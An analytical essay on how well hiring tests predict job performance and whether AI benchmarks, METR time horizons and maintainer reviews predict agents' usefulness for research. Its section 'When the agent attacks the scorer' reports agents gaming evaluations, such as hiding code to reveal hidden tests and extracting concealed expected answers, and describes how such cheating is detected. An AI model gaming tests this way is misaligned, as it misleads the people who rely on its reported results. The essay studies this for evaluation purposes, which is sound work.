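Another objection was that the old and new estimates cover jobs of different complexity. Schmidt and Hunter had reported that general mental ability tests had a validity of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and only 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. Their comparison used 0.51, the figure for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new estimate of 0.31 averages over all levels. Sackett and colleagues defend the averaging as fairer because estimates for other hiring methods also cover all levels. Still, 0.31 may be too low for someone hiring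 engineers.

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) again defended their lower estimates, arguing that without trustworthy information about range restriction, it is better to publish a slight underestimate than risk a large overestimate. In their original paper, they had also calculated how much a correction would change the estimates if employers had hired only the best 5% of applicants by another method whose results correlated at 0.5 with the test. The estimate rose only from 0.33 to 0.36 for work samples and from 0.40 to 0.44 for job knowledge tests.

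These are the largest increases that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible, and their critics might assume larger ones. But the dispute matters much more for tests of general mental ability, where the estimates range from 0.31 to above 0.5. For work samples, even a *u* of 1.5 in every study would raise the estimate only from 0.33 to about 0.46, well below the old figure.

### What a correlation of 0.33 is worth

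Work-sample scores correlate with job performance at 0.33, so they account for about 11% of its variance (0.33 squared). The other 89% comes from everything the test doesn't measure, including effort, luck, colleagues and other skills.

We can also ask how often the test picks out the better workers. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and are related in the usual way, the chance that someone above the median on the test is also above the median on the job is

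1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.33, this is 61%. Of 100 applicants from the top half of the test, about 61 would turn out to be in the top half on the job and 39 in the bottom half. Tossing a coin would give 50 and 50. A job-knowledge test with a validity of 0.40 would get 63 right, and the old estimate of 0.54 for work samples implied 68. If we check the work-sample test against supervisors' actual ratings, with all their errors, the relevant correlation is 0.26 and the figure drops to 58.

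Someone who does very well on the test will probably do only a little better than average on the job. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average, at the 84th percentile, can be expected to perform 0.33 standard deviations above average, at about the 63rd percentile. Giving the test reduces the uncertainty around that forecast by only about 6%.

Even so, such a test can be valuable to an employer who hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that a manager or professional who is one standard deviation above average produces 48% more than an average one. They calculate the average gain in output per person hired, compared with choosing at random, as

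gain = *r* × (standard deviation of output) × (average standardised test score of those hired)

If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, their average score is about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the productivity gain is 0.33 × 48% × 0.8, or about 13%. If the employer hires only the top tenth, the average score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the gain is 28%. Hiring with a test can therefore make a large group noticeably more productive even if the test is a poor guide to any one person.

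A validity coefficient describes whether people with higher scores do better than those with lower scores, so neither calculation predicts how many motors the factory's mechanics will repair. If new tools let every mechanic work twice as fast, the factory's output would double but the coefficient would stay at 0.33. To predict output from a score, the factory would also need to know how many motors a typical mechanic with that score repairs under its current conditions.

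Validity also varies from workplace to workplace. For work samples, Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is above 0.21 in about nine out of ten settings, after allowing for chance differences between studies. For job-knowledge tests, the figure is 0.23. Both kinds of test therefore seem at least slightly useful almost everywhere, but an employer cannot assume that its own test will be as valid as the average.

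### Does a more realistic test predict better?

If Wernimont and Campbell were right, tests that look more like the job should predict it better. The estimates from Sackett and colleagues do not show such a pattern:

| Test | What the applicant does | Estimated validity |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | Performs part of the job | 0.33 |
| Assessment centre | Takes part in a series of simulated work exercises | 0.29 |
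| Situational judgement test | Chooses a response to a described problem at work | 0.26 |
| Job-knowledge test | Answers questions about the job | 0.40 |
| General mental ability test | Solves general reasoning problems | 0.31 |

A written test of job knowledge is less like the job than a work sample, such as repairing a motor, but its estimated validity is 0.07 higher. The estimates come from different studies of different jobs, so the gap may reflect the jobs rather than the tests. Assessment centres, for instance, are most common for higher-level positions. A fair comparison would give the same applicants every kind of test and follow them all into the same job. But if realism were a great advantage, we would expect to see some sign of it in the table.

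A job tryout is even more realistic than a work sample. The employer hires people with little screening, watches them work for six to eight months, and dismisses those who do badly. Schmidt and Hunter's older estimates of validity were 0.44 for job tryouts and 0.54 for work samples. Sackett and colleagues left job tryouts out of their revision because they had too little information, so the comparison may not hold up. It is still surprising that months of real work did not clearly predict performance better than a short test. One explanation Schmidt and Hunter offer is that supervisors dislike dismissing people and gradually lower the standard, which would make the tryout worse at separating good workers from bad ones.

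Interviews provide more direct evidence that consistency helps. An unstructured interview is much like an ordinary conversation, in which the interviewer asks different applicants different questions and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, which is more artificial, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions, usually chosen after a careful study of the job, and scores the answers by a fixed procedure. The newer estimates are 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, so the contrived version predicts more than twice as well.

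Choosing questions that are relevant to the job also seems to help, even when they don't make the test look much more like work. The 59 job-knowledge studies with an average correlation of 0.31 all used tests designed for the job in question. They belonged to a larger set of 164 studies, which averaged 0.22 and included some irrelevant tests, such as a test of mechanical aptitude for stenographers. Personality questionnaires also have higher validity when they ask people how they behave at work instead of how they behave in general (0.25 versus 0.19 for conscientiousness, and 0.23 versus 0.09 for emotional stability).

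Work samples partly measure general ability. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between scores on work samples and ability tests, and they thought range restriction might have lowered that figure. Adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by only 0.06, compared with the 0.12 that Schmidt and Hunter had estimated. An employer who already uses an ability test may therefore learn less from a work sample than its validity of 0.33 suggests.

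### Cashiers who know someone is timing them

People also behave differently during a test. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished maximum performance, which is what people can do, from typical performance, which is what they do on an ordinary day. They found that supermarket cashiers' speed when they knew they were being timed was only weakly related to their speed during normal work.

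A work-sample test usually measures maximum performance. Applicants know that somebody is judging them, want to do well, and have to keep up the effort for only an hour or two. On the job, a cashier may slow down when the queue is short or chat with a regular customer.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation with 138 people who searched the internet for information. The participants' motivation, including their effort and persistence, rose significantly under conditions designed to bring out maximum performance. If everybody tries hard, effort varies less between people, and ability explains more of the differences in their performance. Other research has found that ability is more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance.

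This could account for part of the low validity of hiring tests. Suppose a repair test correlates at 0.8 with mechanics' maximum performance, and maximum performance correlates at 0.4 with typical performance. If the test predicts ordinary work only through maximum performance, its validity for that work is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The test would look mediocre in a validation study even though it is an excellent measure of what mechanics can do. To raise that figure much, the factory would have to measure how hard applicants work when unsupervised.

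Typical performance may not be very stable either. Vineyard owners tried out a 46-minute pruning test in four field studies on three farms, and compared the results with how fast the workers pruned on the job. The test predicted speed in three of the studies but not in the fourth, apparently because those workers' own speed was too inconsistent for a short test to predict well.

Which kind of performance matters more depends on the job. A surgeon's maximum performance may decide whether a patient survives an emergency, while a supermarket mostly needs cashiers who are reasonably quick every day. Research needs some of both, because a project can depend on solving one difficult proof or bug but also takes months of routine checking.

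### From cashiers to researchers

Most of the evidence comes from jobs unlike machine learning research. Sackett and colleagues note that simpler jobs make up a larger part of the validation literature because employers can provide larger samples of workers in those jobs. Schmidt and Hunter wrote that their conclusions applied mainly to the middle 62% of American jobs by complexity, which include skilled manual work and mid-level office work. They mention few scientists, though they do say an employer could give chemists a job-knowledge test.

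Roth and colleagues tested whether the validity of work samples varies with job complexity. They sorted jobs into five levels by how much information a worker has to process, with receptionists at the lowest level, electricians in the middle, computer troubleshooters at the fourth level and scientists at the top. They found no clear linear trend. This is mildly encouraging for applying the 0.33 to programmers, but it is weak evidence. The 54 studies average only about eleven per level, and the shortage of large samples for complex jobs suggests that the top levels had fewer. The true validity could be much higher or lower for scientists than for receptionists without producing a clear trend.

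The results for general mental ability suggest that tests might predict performance in research better than in the average job. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, validity rises at every step from unskilled work to professional jobs. Sackett and colleagues think those figures are too high, but the pattern could still hold if all of them are too high by a similar proportion. It is unknown whether work samples follow the same pattern, but they did not in Roth's data.

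Performance in complex jobs is also harder to measure. Different raters' scores correlate at only 0.48, so even a perfect test could not correlate with one supervisor's ratings at more than about 0.69. Two research managers may disagree about whether a colleague who spent a year on a failed idea did good work, and it may take several more years to find out who was right.

A validity of 0.33 is therefore a reasonable first guess for a programming or research test, but it is not a finding about programmers or researchers. A software company could run its own study, but with 50 engineers the result could easily fall anywhere from 0.06 to 0.56. To estimate a validity of 0.33 to within about 0.1, the company would need around 300 engineers doing the same job, and supervisors who had never seen their scores.

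## Whether evidence about people carries over to AI systems

Even a study of 300 engineers would give the company evidence only about engineers. To apply the result to AI agents, the company would have to assume that a test works on agents for the same reasons it works on people.

An employer who watches a mechanic repair three motors takes four things for granted. If she repairs these motors well, she can probably repair other machines too. At work she will use the same skills, along with ordinary ones the test didn't cover, such as remembering on Tuesday what a customer said on Monday. She wasn't trained specifically to pass this test. And the employer can learn from hundreds of other mechanics whether high scorers tend to do better work. A laboratory that gives an agent a few small research tasks needs all four assumptions to hold for agents as well.

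### A general factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single hypothetical quantity that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. Because of the pattern, a short test can reveal something about a broad ability.

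Benchmark scores follow the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 language model configurations on the same twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the total variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the second only partly confirms the first independently. But *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) had already reported a figure of 65.6% for an older set of models and tests.

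Zhu also tried to predict scores on four benchmarks that are meant to resemble paid work, including GDPval. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for about 77% of the differences between models' scores. Work-sample scores account for only about 11% of the differences in people's job performance. However, Zhu was predicting one test from other tests, which is much easier than predicting how well someone does a job.

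### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If models do have a general ability, we should be able to put them all on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does this. Let *C* be a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and *α* a number that says how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Then

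predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. In the paper's units, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o has 1.77. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and an *α* of 4, the formula predicts scores of 86% for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4o.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers at once by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from enough other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's published index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

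The index assumes that one number can describe a model, so any evidence that models have a single general ability must come from how well that number predicts scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and used it to predict the logarithm of the horizon for the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. A large collection of benchmarks is therefore probably a better measure of a model's general ability than a few research tasks.

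### Good at programming, bad with a mouse

Even with a general factor, a model can be much better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that scores on six well-known benchmarks were all positively correlated, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was just 0.04. Some of the paper's correlations use as few as five models, so that figure could easily be due to chance.

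The gaps are clearer when the tasks differ more. In late 2025, a main author on METR's time-horizon paper wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research. A model with a two-hour horizon for programming would then have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through menus. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Among people, by contrast, the harder skill practically guarantees the easier one, so employers don't check whether a programmer can use a mouse.

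Some of the models' weaknesses matter directly to research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in 2026, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but doing much worse when they needed strategic judgement. A human researcher who could complete such projects would probably have at least passable strategic judgement.

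Even within software, how hard a task is for people only roughly predicts how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and compared each task's estimated difficulty for the systems with how long it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

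A commenter on the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* suggests one reason for such mismatches. Differences in working memory partly explain why some people do better than others on many kinds of mental test. A language model can hold a whole book in its context, so working memory may hardly limit it, and it may instead be limited by something that tests for people weren't designed to measure.

### Skills that nobody thought to test

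A hiring test can leave out skills that nearly every applicant has with little loss of validity, because applicants differ so little in them. The repair test, for example, doesn't check whether a mechanic will recognise her colleagues next week or ask for help when a part is missing. If an AI agent lacks one of these skills, though, leaving it out of the test could make the forecast badly wrong.

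In the sixth week, the researcher who tried sparse attention remembers an odd result from the second and realises that the same bug has come back. A colleague mentions over lunch that somebody tried a similar idea last year. She keeps returning to the problem after a week of failures, and she can tell when to give up. An agent that starts each run afresh has only its instructions and whatever notes or files people give it. This makes little difference in an eight-hour task that comes with everything the agent needs.

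METR's tasks cannot show how much working with other people matters over longer periods. According to the METR author, all of the tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves interaction with a person. If a model had a time horizon of three years, we would not know whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

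The agent's lack of project memory may also come partly from how people set it up. A laboratory could give it a searchable record of old experiments and a way to ask questions, which might give it a better memory of the project than any employee has. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the same agent the same work with and without the record. Evaluators can't run this test on people, because they can't remove a person's memory of earlier work.

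Hiring tests predict job performance poorly partly because people try harder when someone is timing them. This should matter less for agents, because an agent does not slow down at work if it gets the same instructions, tools and computing budget as in the test. A laboratory may give an agent a much smaller budget for everyday jobs than an evaluator would, but the laboratory knows what that budget is.

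### Models built by people who know the test

An applicant might practise on motors for a weekend before a repair test, but an AI developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test, and has good commercial reasons to do so. The METR author points out that automatically scored tasks will therefore overstate real-world performance unless evaluators make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

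Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a pattern we would expect if such training mattered. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, progress was roughly two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, as among other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

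Developers may also train toward a test without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. According to public descriptions, most tasks of about this length were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, and companies were already trying to improve at both. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. In the comments, one of METR's authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution. Another METR employee showed that the exponential trend does not depend on the particular curve METR uses.

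Training a model on checkable tasks gives it real skill at them. Laboratories have plenty of such work, such as making a training script run faster, and the model will be useful for it. But this training makes it harder to infer broad skill from narrow skill. If a mechanic scores well on a test with three motors, we infer that she is good with machines in general because we assume she didn't spend years practising on those three, and we can't assume the same about a model.

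A model may also find benchmark answers online. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a study in which agents with web search found the correct answers to about 3% of questions. This could raise a score by at most about three percentage points, but that figure excludes answers the model memorised in training.

### When the agent attacks the scorer

Some agents get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. For example, in its intermediate submissions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

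How common this is depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both took such shortcuts when tested on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to measure them. METR's *Progress Report* says agents also cheated in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

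Evaluators then have to decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, solves the task honestly in 60, passes by cheating in 20 and fails in 20. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% (60 out of 80) if the evaluator discards the cheated runs.

The choice makes far more difference to a time horizon, because a few long tasks largely determine it:

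| Treatment of cheated runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is too harsh if the agent could also have solved the task without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond competing models.

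There is a good case for using METR's usual rule to predict laboratory work, because an agent that tampers with the scorer in a test might also tamper with the measurements in a real experiment. Staff would then have to discover the tampering and redo the work.

Correcting for cheating also requires finding it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, used language models to read every run, followed by a manual check of each finding. It counted an attempt to cheat only if the agent had acted and its commands showed what it was trying to do. It did not require a stated intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. It included attempts that the agent later undid and excluded eleven borderline cases. *EvilGenie*, which compared ways of detecting shortcuts, found that a language model judged clear cases very effectively and that extra hidden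 tests helped only a little.

### Five releases and a correlation of 0.99

Suppose the laboratory has dealt with all of this and has honest scores for its last five models. It also has a good estimate of labour uplift for the months after each release:

| Release | Benchmark score | Labour uplift | Change in score | Change in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.10 | | |
| 2 | 30 | 1.25 | +10 | +0.15 |
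| 3 | 45 | 1.35 | +15 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 55 | 1.50 | +10 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 70 | 1.60 | +15 | +0.10 |

Scores and uplift correlate at 0.99, far above any correlation in the literature on hiring. But their changes from one release to the next correlate at −1, so whenever the score rose more than usual, uplift rose less than usual.

Both results are correct. Scores rise by about 12.5 points per release and uplift by about 0.125, and these steady trends are so much larger than the departures from them that they produce the 0.99 almost by themselves. The release number would again predict uplift about as well as the score does. The changes remove the shared trend, so they show only whether unusually good scores go with unusually high uplift, and in this example such scores go with unusually low uplift.

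Four changes are far too few to conclude that better scores slow research down. Perhaps staff need time to learn what a new model can do, so each jump in the score affects uplift only after the following release. If we match each change in score with the next change in uplift, we get pairs of 10 and 0.10, 15 and 0.15, and 10 and 0.10, and the correlation becomes +1. The same five models therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption about timing that we can't test with these data.

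A claim that benchmarks track a laboratory's output therefore needs more evidence than that both rise over time. Ho and colleagues found that one mathematics benchmark accounted for 97% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 85% for their whole index. They warned that the higher figure might only be because about ten models had both measurements, since very high correlations are easier to get with few data points.

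Shared trends also weaken the evidence for a general factor. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the fall is uncertain enough that it could be zero. The adjustment also removes real improvement, because newer models are better partly for reasons that benchmarks should detect.

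Comparing models across a wide range of ability also inflates correlations. Suppose scores and usefulness correlate at only 0.33 among models released in the same month, the same as for work-sample tests among people. If scores across several generations of models are spread five times as widely and the underlying relation is the same, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.87. A benchmark could therefore predict usefulness well across generations and still be a mediocre way to choose between models released in the same month.

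Benchmark designers also write new tests with current models in mind. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared in 2024, just as reasoning models did. The newer benchmarks also separate models of similar ability more sharply. Lewis suggests that the acceleration in the Epoch index and in time horizons may therefore come partly from a change in the tests. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

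Running the same models more times or counting each model at several settings would not solve the problem. A laboratory could learn more by giving half of its teams last year's model for a month and the other half the new one. Both groups would have the same chips and colleagues, so a difference in their output would be evidence about the models.

### What is easier with AI systems

In other ways, AI systems are much better subjects than people. An evaluator can run an agent a thousand times from the same starting point, without it getting tired or remembering the last attempt. If it succeeds half the time, a thousand independent runs are enough to estimate its success rate on that task to within about three percentage points. An evaluator can also change one word of the instructions and repeat the experiment. A laboratory can test every model it has trained and try out a few that scored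 badly, whereas employers lose track of the candidates they reject.

Copies of a model also perform alike. An employer that finds a good mechanic has only one, and the next applicant with the same score may turn out badly. A laboratory that finds a good agent can run thousands of copies with the same expected success rate on the same kind of work. The copies also share weaknesses, so an error one makes in reading a graph may recur in every experiment.

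Comparing two models is also easier than measuring how good either one is. The METR author notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their individual time horizons, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Rankings change little when the tests change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the Epoch index with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. In other work that Zhu cites, removing benchmarks with signs of contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but substantially altered how fast an index based on the scores moved each year.

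Lewis argues that we can do little more than rank models by capability. A rise from 130 to 140 on the Epoch index is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, because the size of each step depends on the curve Epoch AI chose to turn scores into capability. Other curves can fit the scores just as well. IQ has the same weakness, even though psychologists have thousands of test-takers and Epoch AI has about 200 models.

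Time horizons have more meaningful units, but their levels are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between human testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A model with a reported horizon of ten hours could then have a true horizon of a little over four hours, or of 23 hours.

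## What automatically scored tasks leave out

A time horizon also depends on how the agent's work is graded. In METR's collection, a program usually grades it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), developers who maintain three software projects judged code that a program had already graded. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes by the program's grades and about 8 minutes by the developers' judgments.

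A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code. A developer called a maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it, or accept it into the project. Laboratories review their own code in much the same way, so a change that no maintainer would accept is probably unfinished by a laboratory's standards too.

### Working code that was not ready to use

METR had made a smaller comparison the year before in its *Research Update* (2025), using 18 requested changes from two large open-source projects. The changes had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. One request was for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several symbols.

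An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each change without help. METR then ran the original developer's tests, which the agent had not seen. For the text-cutting function, 26 tests compared the output with the right answer for emoji, Hindi, Chinese and so on.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's contrived tasks would have predicted a similar rate. The model's time horizon on them was about an hour, which implies a success rate somewhat below 50% on tasks that take 1.3 hours. So the contrived tasks were a fair guide to whether the agent could get the core of a real change working.

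METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Every change had at least three of these five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
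| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from those in the first row, the faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed, so passing did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work.

However, only four of the changes had passed. Even if half of all passing changes were acceptable, all four would be unacceptable one time in sixteen. The reviewers also worked for METR and knew that an AI system had written the code.

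The rejected changes could still save time. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time it took to write one from scratch. A laboratory might be happy with an agent that does two-thirds of the work if someone has time to finish it.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets an issue and the code as it was at the time, and a program checks the agent's change by running tests that came with the human solution. For a 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (which produces documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 changes for 95 of the issues, written by five models ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet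 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers did not know who had written each change. They would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. Maintainers' judgments vary, so a change that passed one review may fail another. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

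Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after this adjustment. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

With only 47 human changes in the sample, the true human acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the value most favourable to the models, the average gap would still be about 16 points. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one maintainer in the study, we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

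Maintainers gave a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes had poor code quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the problem even though the tests passed. The acceptance rate hardly improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only failures of code quality. Its work was closer to acceptable, which the acceptance rate alone would not have shown. GPT-5 was considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

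METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests. But agents had only one attempt, which was harsh because a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions or one round of comments might have fixed many of the faults, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The horizons of 50 and 8 minutes are rough because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them its firmest result about horizons.

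### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concluded this because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains how real projects produce tests that are too strict. A developer writes a test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with other contributors, so the test can reject other acceptable solutions. For example, an issue might require an error message when a file is empty, while the test checks for the exact words "no data found". An agent that writes "file is empty" has solved the problem but fails the test.

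METR had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 issues. But METR did not choose these changes at random, so OpenAI may still be right about the tests it audited.

Strict tests and memorised answers distort scores more when they occur together. Suppose the tests for 50 of the 500 issues require a detail that nobody could guess from the issue. An excellent programmer who had never seen the solutions would score 90%, and a model that remembered them could score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect better memory rather than programming skill.

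In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. That score may understate how close the model is to human work. If maintainers would accept only 68% of good human changes, as in METR's study, 49.1% would be about 72% of the human level. Because FrontierCode uses different problems from SWE-bench Verified, its scores can't be used to determine whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed since 2025.

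### Sixteen features of messy work

Code review is only one of the ways in which real work is messier than a benchmark. In their paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that might make real work harder for agents. These included:

- mistakes that the agent cannot undo
- surroundings that change while it works
- a need to coordinate with others in real time
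- a limited supply of some resource
- no explicit description of how its work will be scored
- a situation unlike anything it is likely to have seen before

The messiness score is the number of features a task has, from 0 to 16. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so Kwa and colleagues compared agents' success on each task with what its length alone would predict. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. An agent expected to complete half of all one-hour tasks might complete only about a third of those with two more features than usual.

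The average task had 3.2 of the messiness features, and no task had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Extending the same straight line from 3.2 to 12 features would lower the success rate by about 70 percentage points, which is more than many agents' success rate on the average task. The relation must therefore flatten out or change, so we cannot use the analysis to predict how often an agent would succeed at a research project. Messiness also explained only about a quarter of the differences in success that remained after accounting for task length.

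Kwa and colleagues then looked at whether models were improving more slowly on messier tasks. Success rates were lower on those tasks, but they rose at a similar pace and showed no sign of levelling off. This suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it, at least for models up to early 2025 and for tasks with at most eight of the features.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By 2026, these tasks were too easy for the best models. METR's update of November 20, 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer and others that were more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

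*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a week, but twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Both figures are approximate because METR estimated most of the human times in the new collection instead of measuring them.

Mistakes in measuring how long tasks take people could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have done METR's harder tasks, though he could not check this without more data. If so, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR's times suggest, and horizons may be growing faster than METR reports. He also found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons of the models he studied by 28% to 47%.

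The results were weaker on tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is real research with slow feedback. A designer may need weeks to find out that agents can cheat on an evaluation, or that it gives the best and worst models the same score.

Even so, models had improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar may have been lower than what METR would need to use a design, but the change over one year suggests that models can improve at this kind of work even when no program can score it.

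The other task on which models did worse than people was grading philosophical arguments. No laboratory needs this done, but the task could still be a useful predictor of research automation if the same skill helps a researcher judge, for example, whether a colleague's explanation of a failed training run makes sense before anyone uses compute to test it.

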